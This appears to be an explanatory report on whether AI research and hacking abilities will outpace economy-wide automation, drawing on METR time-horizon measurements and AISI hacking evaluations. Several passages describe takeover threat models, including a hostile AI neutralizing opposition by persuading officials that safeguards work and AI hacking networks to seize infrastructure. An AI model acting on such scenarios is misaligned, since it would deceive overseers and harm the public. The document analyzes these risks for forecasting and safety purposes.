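# How to tell whether AI research and hacking ability are advancing ahead of economy-wide automation

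## The two possible orders and what would count as evidence for each

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve faster at some kinds of work than at others, and the order in which they master them affects how much warning people get before AI becomes dangerous. The two fields that matter most for that danger are AI research and development (AI R&D) and hacking. AI R&D is the research and engineering that people do to build and improve AI systems, and an AI that could do all of it could build its own successors. Hacking, meaning serious attacks on computer networks, could give an AI system or its operators control of machines, money and infrastructure. Both fields employ few people, and most paid work is in other areas, such as sales, teaching, nursing, bookkeeping or driving.

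Forecasters disagree about which of two orders AI progress will follow. In the narrow-first order, AI becomes very good at AI research and hacking while it still cannot do most other paid work. In the broad-first order, AI can do most paid work, and is already doing most of it, before it can automate AI research or carry out attacks on the scale a takeover would need. A takeover means that AI systems, or a small group using them, seize power that nobody else can take back.

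Forecasts of when AI will automate a field can shift by years depending on how "automate" is defined. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, asks how far output would fall if every human left the field. At "adequacy", AIs alone would make some progress, however slow. At "parity", losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the humans. At "supremacy", output would rise without the humans, as it would in chess. Cotra judged in April 2026 that AI research was very close to adequacy but probably not there, and that an all-AI research staff would get stuck within weeks. The same scale applies to farming or finance, so it can be used to compare automation of AI research with automation of the wider economy.

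### Why the order matters

Much of the worry about the narrow-first order rests on an argument in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* by Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The argument concerns a "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Some set of AI abilities brings about that point after a delay, and some set, perhaps a different one, makes the world economy grow faster after its own delay. Nothing guarantees that the two sets match or that the delays are similar.

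Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the economy might change more slowly. The skills for winning in politics or war could be easier to develop than the skills for running everything else. New abilities appear first in systems that are expensive to run, and an AI that costs a million dollars a day could still steer a political faction but would be too expensive to replace clerks. Faster growth needs new products, factories and chip plants, while a hostile AI needs only to neutralize its opposition, perhaps by persuading officials that the existing safeguards work. Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent, since European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth picked up only around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying on the analogy and grants that the point of no return could also come years after growth takes off.

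In a narrow-first world, unemployment, wages and growth could all look ordinary when a takeover becomes possible. Some researchers think that may happen soon. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

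People get more warning if broad automation comes first. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett for the research group Epoch AI, predicts disruptive waves of automation and a profound shift in public opinion before AI causes explosive growth or medical progress. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* includes a similar scenario, a "turbocharged economy" in which people learn by trial and error to handle AI agents of roughly human level, many lose their jobs, and an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) begins only later. People who hand most work and decisions to AI may still lose influence step by step without any attack, but they would see it happening.

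### The case for broad-first

Erdil and Barnett argue that AI would automate many routine jobs before it could do a researcher's job, which takes much more than abstract reasoning. They went through 14 tasks that a US occupational database lists for medical scientists and guessed that only 6 need nothing beyond words, logic or mathematics, including just one of the five most important. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, and it classed much of the work as needing physical presence or skilled use of computer programs. An AI that could do all this, coordinate with colleagues and keep a long project on course could also do many routine jobs, and they argue that businesses would already have automated those.

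They also argue that whoever owns capable AI should earn more by selling it to ordinary businesses than by using it for research. By their estimate, research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labor productivity since 1988, and the country spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor.

Even if AI automates AI research early, a shortage of computing power may limit the gains, because research needs experiments as well as ideas. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however plentiful the other becomes. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research had the same elasticity, the textbook formula with equal weights on the two inputs implies that unlimited research effort on a fixed stock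 of computers would raise output only about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett conclude that a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself by many orders of magnitude without new chips, is unlikely. They concede that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself.

Some of these arguments are much more relevant to the order than others. Medical scientists handle toxic samples, whereas AI researchers work almost entirely at computers, so the medical example is weak evidence about AI R&D. The argument about money concerns where AI earns most, but a company may want better AI more than it wants this year's revenue. The elasticity affects how fast AI improves *after* it has automated AI research, whether that happens before or after economy-wide automation. The remaining argument is that AI R&D takes as much planning, coordination and sustained attention as other office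 work. That seems right, and critics of the essay have mostly conceded it.

### The replies

One critic agrees that AI R&D is not fundamentally much easier to automate than other remote work, but expects it to be automated earlier because AI companies will try it first and have more data and expertise for it. Other replies give three more reasons. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them saves money even while AI is expensive to run. Regulation is hardly an obstacle, unlike in medicine. Mistakes also do less harm, because a research program can discard its bad ideas and benefit from its best ones, while a surgeon has to get it right every time.

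The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the order depends mainly on how easily a computer can check the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything. OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but cannot do the job of Patel's video editor. AI succeeded early in mathematics because proofs can be checked, and AI research has similar measures, such as how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published eleven days earlier, makes the bolder claim that persistently working through known ideas should achieve more in AI development than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and settling conjectures is only a means to it, whereas an AI company wants a training recipe that works.

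People disagree about how checkable AI research is. Cindy Wu, one of the people Patel answers, objects that someone has to define a metric first, and that turning a vague goal into a metric an AI cannot game is most of the work. Patel responds that improvements in training data have come mainly from better filtering and from synthetic data, which AI researchers work on without expertise in any other field. A comment on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) raises a separate doubt, that AI may do well on very long programming tasks partly because they are easy to split among many agents that know little of the whole. If so, research that is hard to split would be harder for AI than those results suggest.

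By November 2026 the two sides disagreed mainly about probabilities and dates. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil, who had moved to Google DeepMind, gave a software-only singularity a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 percent, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. A software-only singularity is narrow-first almost by definition, since it needs only code and existing computers, so even Erdil, who co-wrote the broad-first essay, gives the narrow-first order a substantial chance.

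### Both at once

The two abilities might also arrive together. Kokotajlo describes a world in which the important skills are closely related, so that AI goes from doing nothing important, to doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply. The Epoch AI premise, taken literally, implies nearly the same thing. If AI R&D takes the same skills as other remote work, AI should become able to do both at about the same time, and physical work later.

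How companies trained models in 2025 is some evidence against a single general skill. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments for particular abilities, such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. If models learn skills one at a time, the order depends heavily on what developers choose to train.

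A fast transition could also make the order hard to see. Patel expects AI that excels at AI research to lead to generally capable AI within about a year. In annual statistics, narrow and broad ability would then seem to arrive together, although the danger might fall in the months between them. If Erdil and Barnett are right about computing power but wrong about the order, the gap could last much longer, with AI doing its own research but still performing poorly at most jobs.

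### A grid for the indicators

A capability measure records what AI systems can do in tests. A use measure records what people use them for, or the effects of that use. Each can cover narrow or broad work, which gives four combinations.

| | Narrow work (AI research, hacking) | Broad work (most other paid work) |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability measures** | Time horizons on software and AI research tasks; tests of hacking without human help | Time horizons on other kinds of task; the Remote Labor Index and similar tests on paid work; estimates of AI exposure |
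| **Use measures** | Uplift of AI researchers; the share of an AI company's research that AI does; acceleration of AI progress | Employment by occupation; the labor share; productivity; investment |

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 or 80 percent. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI on remote freelance projects. AI exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or team's work. Acceleration is the factor by which overall AI progress exceeds an earlier pace, whatever the cause. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits.

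Some indicators fit the grid badly. Acceleration is listed under narrow use because AI assistance is one of its causes, but more computing power can also cause it. Investment in data centers funds both research and services for ordinary customers, and it depends on investors' expectations as well as current use of AI. Inference cost, the cost of running a trained model on a task, belongs to neither row, but it helps determine which capabilities get used. An AI that does an accountant's work for ten times an accountant's salary will score well on a test without affecting accountants' employment. At the same price, it might still be worth using as an AI researcher.

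Narrow use is probably the hardest cell to fill from public data. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* is named after the standard database of about 1,000 US jobs, whose descriptions are too broad for tracking the automation of AI research. Outsiders depend largely on figures that AI companies choose to publish, and even heavy use is ambiguous evidence about full automation. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, which some observers take as a sign that full automation is on the way. They may be right, but AI could also multiply research output while still depending on people, just as tractors, in Cotra's comparison, multiply the output of a farm that would produce nothing without people.

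### Comparing the wrong cells

The commonest error is to compare a narrow capability measure with a broad use measure, for instance hacking tests with employment data. Suppose AI became able to do AI research and most office work in the same month, and businesses then took five years to reorganize around it. Test scores for hacking and research would be spectacular, employment would barely move, and an observer who looked only at those two things would conclude that narrow ability had come five years early. The arithmetic is simple:

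*(date of broad use − date of narrow capability) = (date of broad capability − date of narrow capability) + adoption lag*

Only the first term on the right concerns the order of capabilities. The adoption lag can be long. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, notes that it took more than forty years to redesign factories around electric power, and lists current obstacles such as scattered company data, unsettled liability and professional licensing. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes self-improving AI seriously but still argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

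Slow adoption may not explain the whole gap either. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, wrote that the abilities of AI agents have grown exponentially while the wider economy seems almost unchanged, which is this diagonal comparison. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) attributes part of the difference to coordination, because tests mostly grade a single agent while firms need many agents that work well together. If that is right, some of what looks like slow adoption is due to a capability that AI still lacks and few tests measure.

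Unequal standards can also produce the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that AI mastered ordinary jobs first. Tawil reports that in spring 2026 expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as at least equal to a professional's on 83 percent of a set of tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's test of common work tasks. That same season, Cotra doubted that AI agents could keep AI research going on their own. The two are not comparable, because the GDPval score covers separate tasks, while Cotra was judging whether AI could sustain a whole field without people. AI did much worse on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects would take a freelancer days, with the best system at that time scoring about 4 percent.

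The sound comparison is between capabilities, in the top row, on tasks of similar length and messiness. Comparing use with use is better than comparing capability in one area with use in the other, though AI companies can adopt their own tools as soon as they work and hospitals cannot.

### Levels, growth rates and timing

Even within the top row, a level and a growth rate can support opposite orders. In an invented example, AI has a time horizon of 20 hours on AI research, doubling every 6 months, and 2 hours on other office work, doubling every 3 months. Narrow ability is ten times higher, but broad ability is growing twice as fast. Which kind of work AI can take over first depends on how long a task it must be able to handle in each. The wait for each is its doubling time multiplied by log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon).

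| Horizon required | AI research gets there in | Other office work gets there in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 14 months | 17 months |
| 1,000 hours | 34 months | 27 months |

The lines cross at about 200 hours, after 20 months. The same data therefore imply a narrow-first outcome if the requirement is below 200 hours and a broad-first outcome if it is above. The requirement may differ between the two kinds of work, and nobody knows it for either. A claim about the order needs a starting level, a growth rate and an estimate of the requirement, which is usually a guess.

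Some indicators are leading, meaning they change before the event one wants to foresee, and others are lagging, meaning they change after it. Capability tests are leading indicators, but they produce false alarms. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* uses GDPval as a cautionary example. GDPval was among the most realistic tests available, but AI models overtook the human professionals soon after its release, and Epoch AI now calls complex benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to foresee when AI will do people's jobs. Signs of adoption among the earliest users come next, and Tawil suggests looking for them in company spending on AI and the hiring of junior staff in exposed professions. Imas expects effects on wages before effects on employment.

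Total output probably responds late. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. Suppose the AI part is 0.1 percent of the economy and doubles every year while the rest grows by 2 percent. Total growth is then 2.1 percent at the start and 2.7 percent three years later, which is still normal for a good year. It reaches 4.8 percent after five years and almost 20 percent after eight. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but total growth rises because that part becomes a larger share of the economy. Someone watching only total output would therefore notice the change only after the AI part had been doubling for years.

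### What each order predicts

| Cell | Narrow-first | Broad-first | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow capability | Very high early, including whole research projects and large attacks | Good on single tasks, short of whole projects until late | Reaches high levels at about the same time as broad capability |
| Broad capability | Poor on whole jobs and long, messy projects | High across many occupations before AI can run AI research | Rises in step with narrow capability |
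| Narrow use | AI does most of the research at AI companies; AI progress accelerates | AI speeds up researchers, who remain necessary | AI replaces researchers about when it could replace other office staff |
| Broad use | Close to normal, apart from investment in AI | Large changes in wages, employment and the labor share beforehand | Close to normal at first, then large changes after the adoption lag |

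*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030 and gives a sense of how large those "large changes" could be. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 percent a year, the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The broad-first order, in which AI does *most* paid work before it can automate AI research, should change economic statistics at least that much. In the modest scenario, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

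Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects the impact on labor to look normal before it looks existential, so small effects could be the early stage of a broad-first transition or just another wave of automation. Calm employment figures are good evidence that a broad-first transition is not yet far along, but they can't distinguish narrow-first from both-together, because employment would stay calm for a while in either case. Broad capability can distinguish them. If AI still fails at long, messy projects outside software when it begins to run its own research, the order is narrow-first. If it succeeds at them but employers are slow to use it, the abilities have arrived together and only their use is late.

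## Comparing the length of task AI can complete in different kinds of work

Test scores are hard to compare across fields, because the tasks behind a 60 percent score in programming and a 60 percent score in accounting may differ greatly in difficulty. The time horizon avoids this problem by measuring difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. This lets researchers compare a two-hour horizon in programming with a two-minute horizon in operating a web browser. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the method for software in 2025 and applied it to other fields a few months later.

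### How METR estimates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and rewriting a trading program to run about 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

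They first timed professionals with about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a single very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no human timings for them.

They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and scored each run automatically as a success or a failure. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, describes the decline:

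*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))*

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds, *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and *β* that best match the model's record. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is one half. Each doubling of *t* divides the odds of success by e^β. On METR's software tasks, *β* averages roughly 0.6, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8.

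The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so β · log₂(h/t) must equal ln 4. With β at 0.6, *t* is about a fifth of *h*. The measured 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should succeed on about 80 percent of 24-minute tasks, 65 percent of one-hour tasks, 35 percent of four-hour tasks and 14 percent of 16-hour tasks.

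A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not, as people often assume, to how long the AI works alone. AI agents usually finish several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

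The human times also reflect how long a task takes someone new to the project. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI's success rate was consistent with the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might take a colleague who knows the project half an hour to an hour and a half.

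### Software horizons up to November 2026

The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Over that period it doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80 percent horizon doubled at nearly the same rate.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the length of task that 14 models can complete. The table gives four of those estimates, plus the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 quoted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

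| Model | 50 percent horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen toward the bottom because the suite was running out of tasks that the best models failed. The upper end is less than three times the lower end for o3 but more than twelve times for Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

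The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. On the larger suite, it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks, since the old suite gives 165 and 109 days for the same periods. The choice of starting year matters for forecasts because task length would grow about sevenfold in a year at the slower of the larger suite's two rates and seventeenfold at the faster.

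Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how quickly such figures go out of date. In mid-January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for faster growth and guessed a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within two months, the estimate for Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, half of that median. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called the software forecasts much too conservative but warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

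METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 with results from a new suite that has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be at the top of the range Cotra thought likely in January. If the growth continued, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours by mid-2027. Kwa and colleagues, extrapolating the slower trend since 2019, had expected it to reach that length between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

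### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares fields using nine existing benchmarks with public scores and almost no new tests. METR estimated how long people would need for the questions and fitted the same logistic curve. Where a benchmark published only an overall percentage, METR assumed a steepness of 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce that percentage. This is much rougher than running every task eight times. The human times were rough too. For one mathematics benchmark, Thomas Kwa timed himself on the questions.

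| Kind of work | Horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use (clicking through websites and desktop programs) | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | estimated by a different method | about 20 months |

Software was therefore in line with other intellectual tasks. Visual computer use was about two years behind but improving about as fast. Self-driving improved far more slowly. METR found no field in which task length was clearly growing more slowly than exponentially.

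Computer use is the most informative row for judging the order in which work will be automated, because so much office work consists of operating programs that other people designed. The row rests on only two benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena. The OSWorld paper attributed 75 percent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests a narrow defect that developers might fix quickly. METR said it had too few fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields would catch up or stagnate.

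The 2025 figures can be used to check newer estimates. If the horizon for computer use was 2 minutes in March 2025, 50 times shorter than 100 minutes, and doubled every four months, it should have reached roughly one hour by November 2026. A new estimate well above an hour would mean computer use was catching up with software, and an estimate of ten minutes would mean it was falling behind. The horizon for self-driving would have doubled only once in that time.

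### How a lag between two fields grows or shrinks

Suppose AI can complete 16-hour tasks in field A and 10-minute tasks in field B. A's horizon is 96 times as long, or about 6.6 doublings ahead. If both horizons double every 4 months, B will take about 26 months to reach 16 hours. A improves at the same rate, so B stays about 26 months behind. After a year, A's horizon is 128 hours and B's is 80 minutes. A seems to pull further ahead on a chart in hours, although the ratio and the lag have not changed.

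The result is quite different if B's horizon grows at another rate. In the table A doubles every 4 months throughout.

| B's doubling time | Ratio of A to B after a year | Time B needs to reach A's present level | Change in the lag per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 48 | 20 months | 3 months shorter |
| 4 months | 96 | 26 months | none |
| 7 months | 234 | 46 months | 9 months longer |
| 20 months | 507 | 11 years | 4 years longer |

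The lag follows the same formula as the waits in the earlier example, with A's present horizon as the requirement:

*lag = (B's doubling time) × log₂(A's horizon ÷ B's horizon)*

*change in the lag per month = (B's doubling time ÷ A's doubling time) − 1*

The lag depends on the logarithm of the present gap between the two horizons, so even a large error in that gap has a limited effect. If A's true horizon were 8 hours rather than 16, the lag at equal growth would be 4 months shorter and would remain so. Assuming that B doubles every 4 months when it really takes 7 would underestimate the lag by 20 months at the start, and the error would grow by 9 months every year. It is therefore more useful to check growth rates before present horizons when judging whether narrow abilities are pulling away.

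By this test, METR's 2025 comparison gives little support to the idea that the length of task AI can complete was growing faster in software than in computer use. A fiftyfold gap with equal growth rates means that computer use stays about two years behind software. Task length was growing much faster in software than in driving. Even with a two-year lag, AI research and hacking ability could still advance ahead of economy-wide automation, since a lot can change in two years if AI starts to do its own research.

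Equal doubling times may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizon for computer use was 2 minutes in 2025. If other fields resemble software, its next few doublings would be easy, and a rapid burst of them would not prove that computer use was about to catch up. But Fithian's curve comes from software tasks and may not have the same flat stretch in other fields.

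### Errors in the human times

The longest tasks matter most for measuring the latest models, but the data on them is the weakest. Of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more in the January 2026 suite, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated how long the others would take. Timing a person for a week is expensive. Most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors matter by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed more. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised them by 28 to 47 percent.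 By the lag formula, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months if the horizon doubles every four months.

These results are reassuring about growth rates, but ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of error. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the measured growth would be too slow. An error that affects every task equally shifts all the horizons together and does not change the doubling time, but an error that varies with task length does. Kwa and colleagues suspected such an error in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, where the horizon seemed to double every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks. They suspected that the annotators had underestimated how long the easy problems in particular would take, which would have made early models look worse and progress look faster.

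Differences in how human completion times are measured affect comparisons between fields more than trends within software. METR's computer-use figures rely on the length of recorded demonstrations, its mathematics figures partly on one person's speed, and its software figures on the speed of contractors who had never seen the project. These differences alone could produce a fivefold difference in time horizon between two fields. They probably can't account for the gap of 40 to 100 times for computer use.

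### Work that is easy to check and work that is not

METR chose tasks that a program can score, and AI companies train their models on the same kind of task. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the method works best where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, since tasks that take few resources to run and score are also easy to train on.

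Early evidence suggested that this would lower the horizon but not slow its growth. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty or a situation that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved on both at a similar rate. However, these tasks were scored automatically, so even the messier ones were quite tidy compared with office work.

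One new task in METR's November 2026 suite asked models to design a test of AI that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged the designs. They rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it, but they considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The suite has few tasks like these, and METR has no good way to tell how fast models are improving at them. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change to the suite and was not surprised by the results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

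Two days before METR's update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures for tasks that the company's researchers hand to AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 percent of complex programming tasks for the systems that run finished models. The 46 percent success rate suggests a 50 percent horizon of roughly two hours, compared with about forty hours on METR's suite.

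The gap looks even wider at 80 percent reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inside OpenAI and Google with the METR horizons expected of the same models from their scores on other benchmarks. The expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly than the METR trend from June to October 2026. If that continues, AI research as people actually do it is like field B, which has the longer doubling time, and AI's horizon on it will fall further behind its horizon on METR's tasks.

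The factor of 33 probably overstates the weakness of the models. In METR's small experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If the company's task lengths are the times its own staff would need, that difference alone would reduce the gap to a factor of between two and seven. Real assignments also include some that nobody could complete as described. If more than a fifth are like that, models cannot reach an 80 percent success rate at any task length. Critics raised the problem of impossible tasks with Naam, whose METR figures are also inferred from other scores. The slower growth is harder to dismiss, but it is based on about four months of data from one company.

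Very large software projects, such as those in the post on easy-to-verify tasks from the AI safety group Redwood Research, further complicate the comparison if many agents can share the work. METR's definition doesn't treat such work as one long task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. An AI could therefore finish a project that would take a person a year by splitting it into independent pieces, and still have a horizon of a few hours.

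AI research, like accounting and law, includes plenty of work that a computer can check and plenty that it can't, such as choosing what to study next. Comparing METR's software horizon with AI's performance on messy office work will show a huge lead for narrow ability, but much of that lead may come from comparing checkable work with uncheckable work. On messy tasks, AI research might be barely ahead of other fields. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. This is closer to the mixed results inside OpenAI than to a horizon of a work week.

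### Jobs that a horizon does not describe

In some fields longer tasks are not harder for AI, so a time horizon has no meaning there. METR found this with questions about videos, where Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent correctly for clips under two minutes and still 67 percent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this trend gives a horizon above 1,000 minutes, but a question about a long video may require no more steps than one about a short clip. In a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison when doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by less than about 28 percent for most models.

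Much ordinary work may be like the videos. A pharmacist's eight-hour day consists largely of short tasks, which do not count as one eight-hour task under METR's definition. The job may require a time horizon of only a few minutes, but with very high reliability. On the logistic curve with β at 0.6, a 99 percent horizon is about 200 times shorter than a 50 percent one, so a model that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 12 minutes. This extrapolates to a part of the curve that METR has not measured, because measuring it would require many more short tasks. It still gives a rough estimate of how much AI research benefits from tolerating failed attempts.

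A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore poor evidence about jobs in general, though many people use it that way. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople sharing METR's chart in ways that imply AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR does not claim this. Its tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity (though hacking needs its own tests), and they leave out the colleagues, customers and unstated expectations that are part of most jobs. When METR judged the agents' work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, the agents did substantially worse.

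The cross-domain comparison also leaves out most of the economy. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that its nine benchmarks test hardly any of the skills they require. METR expects time horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also expects the date of full automation, of both AI research and the wider economy, to depend on the last skills that AI acquires. Benchmarks that AI companies can easily train on are unlikely to test those skills.

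## Measuring how well AI can hack without human help

METR's software suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, but solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence that an AI could break into a company's network and stay there. Researchers therefore test hacking in increasingly realistic settings. Short tasks show whether a model has particular skills, and simulated company networks show whether it can combine them in one long attack. Tests on real software, where nobody has planted a weakness, show whether it can find flaws that people have missed. Real-world incidents involve actual defenders, but it is often hard to tell how much of the work the AI did.

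### Short tasks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its "narrow" suite has 96 tasks, each of which requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small isolated system. The easiest tasks would suit a data analyst with no security training, and the hardest need a specialist with ten years' experience. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from just over a tenth in early 2024.

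AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, converts such results into time horizons with METR's method. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The paper focuses on the 80 percent horizon and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. (A token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word, that the model reads or writes.) Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

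In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The horizon grows almost sixfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with almost threefold at the older one. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out.

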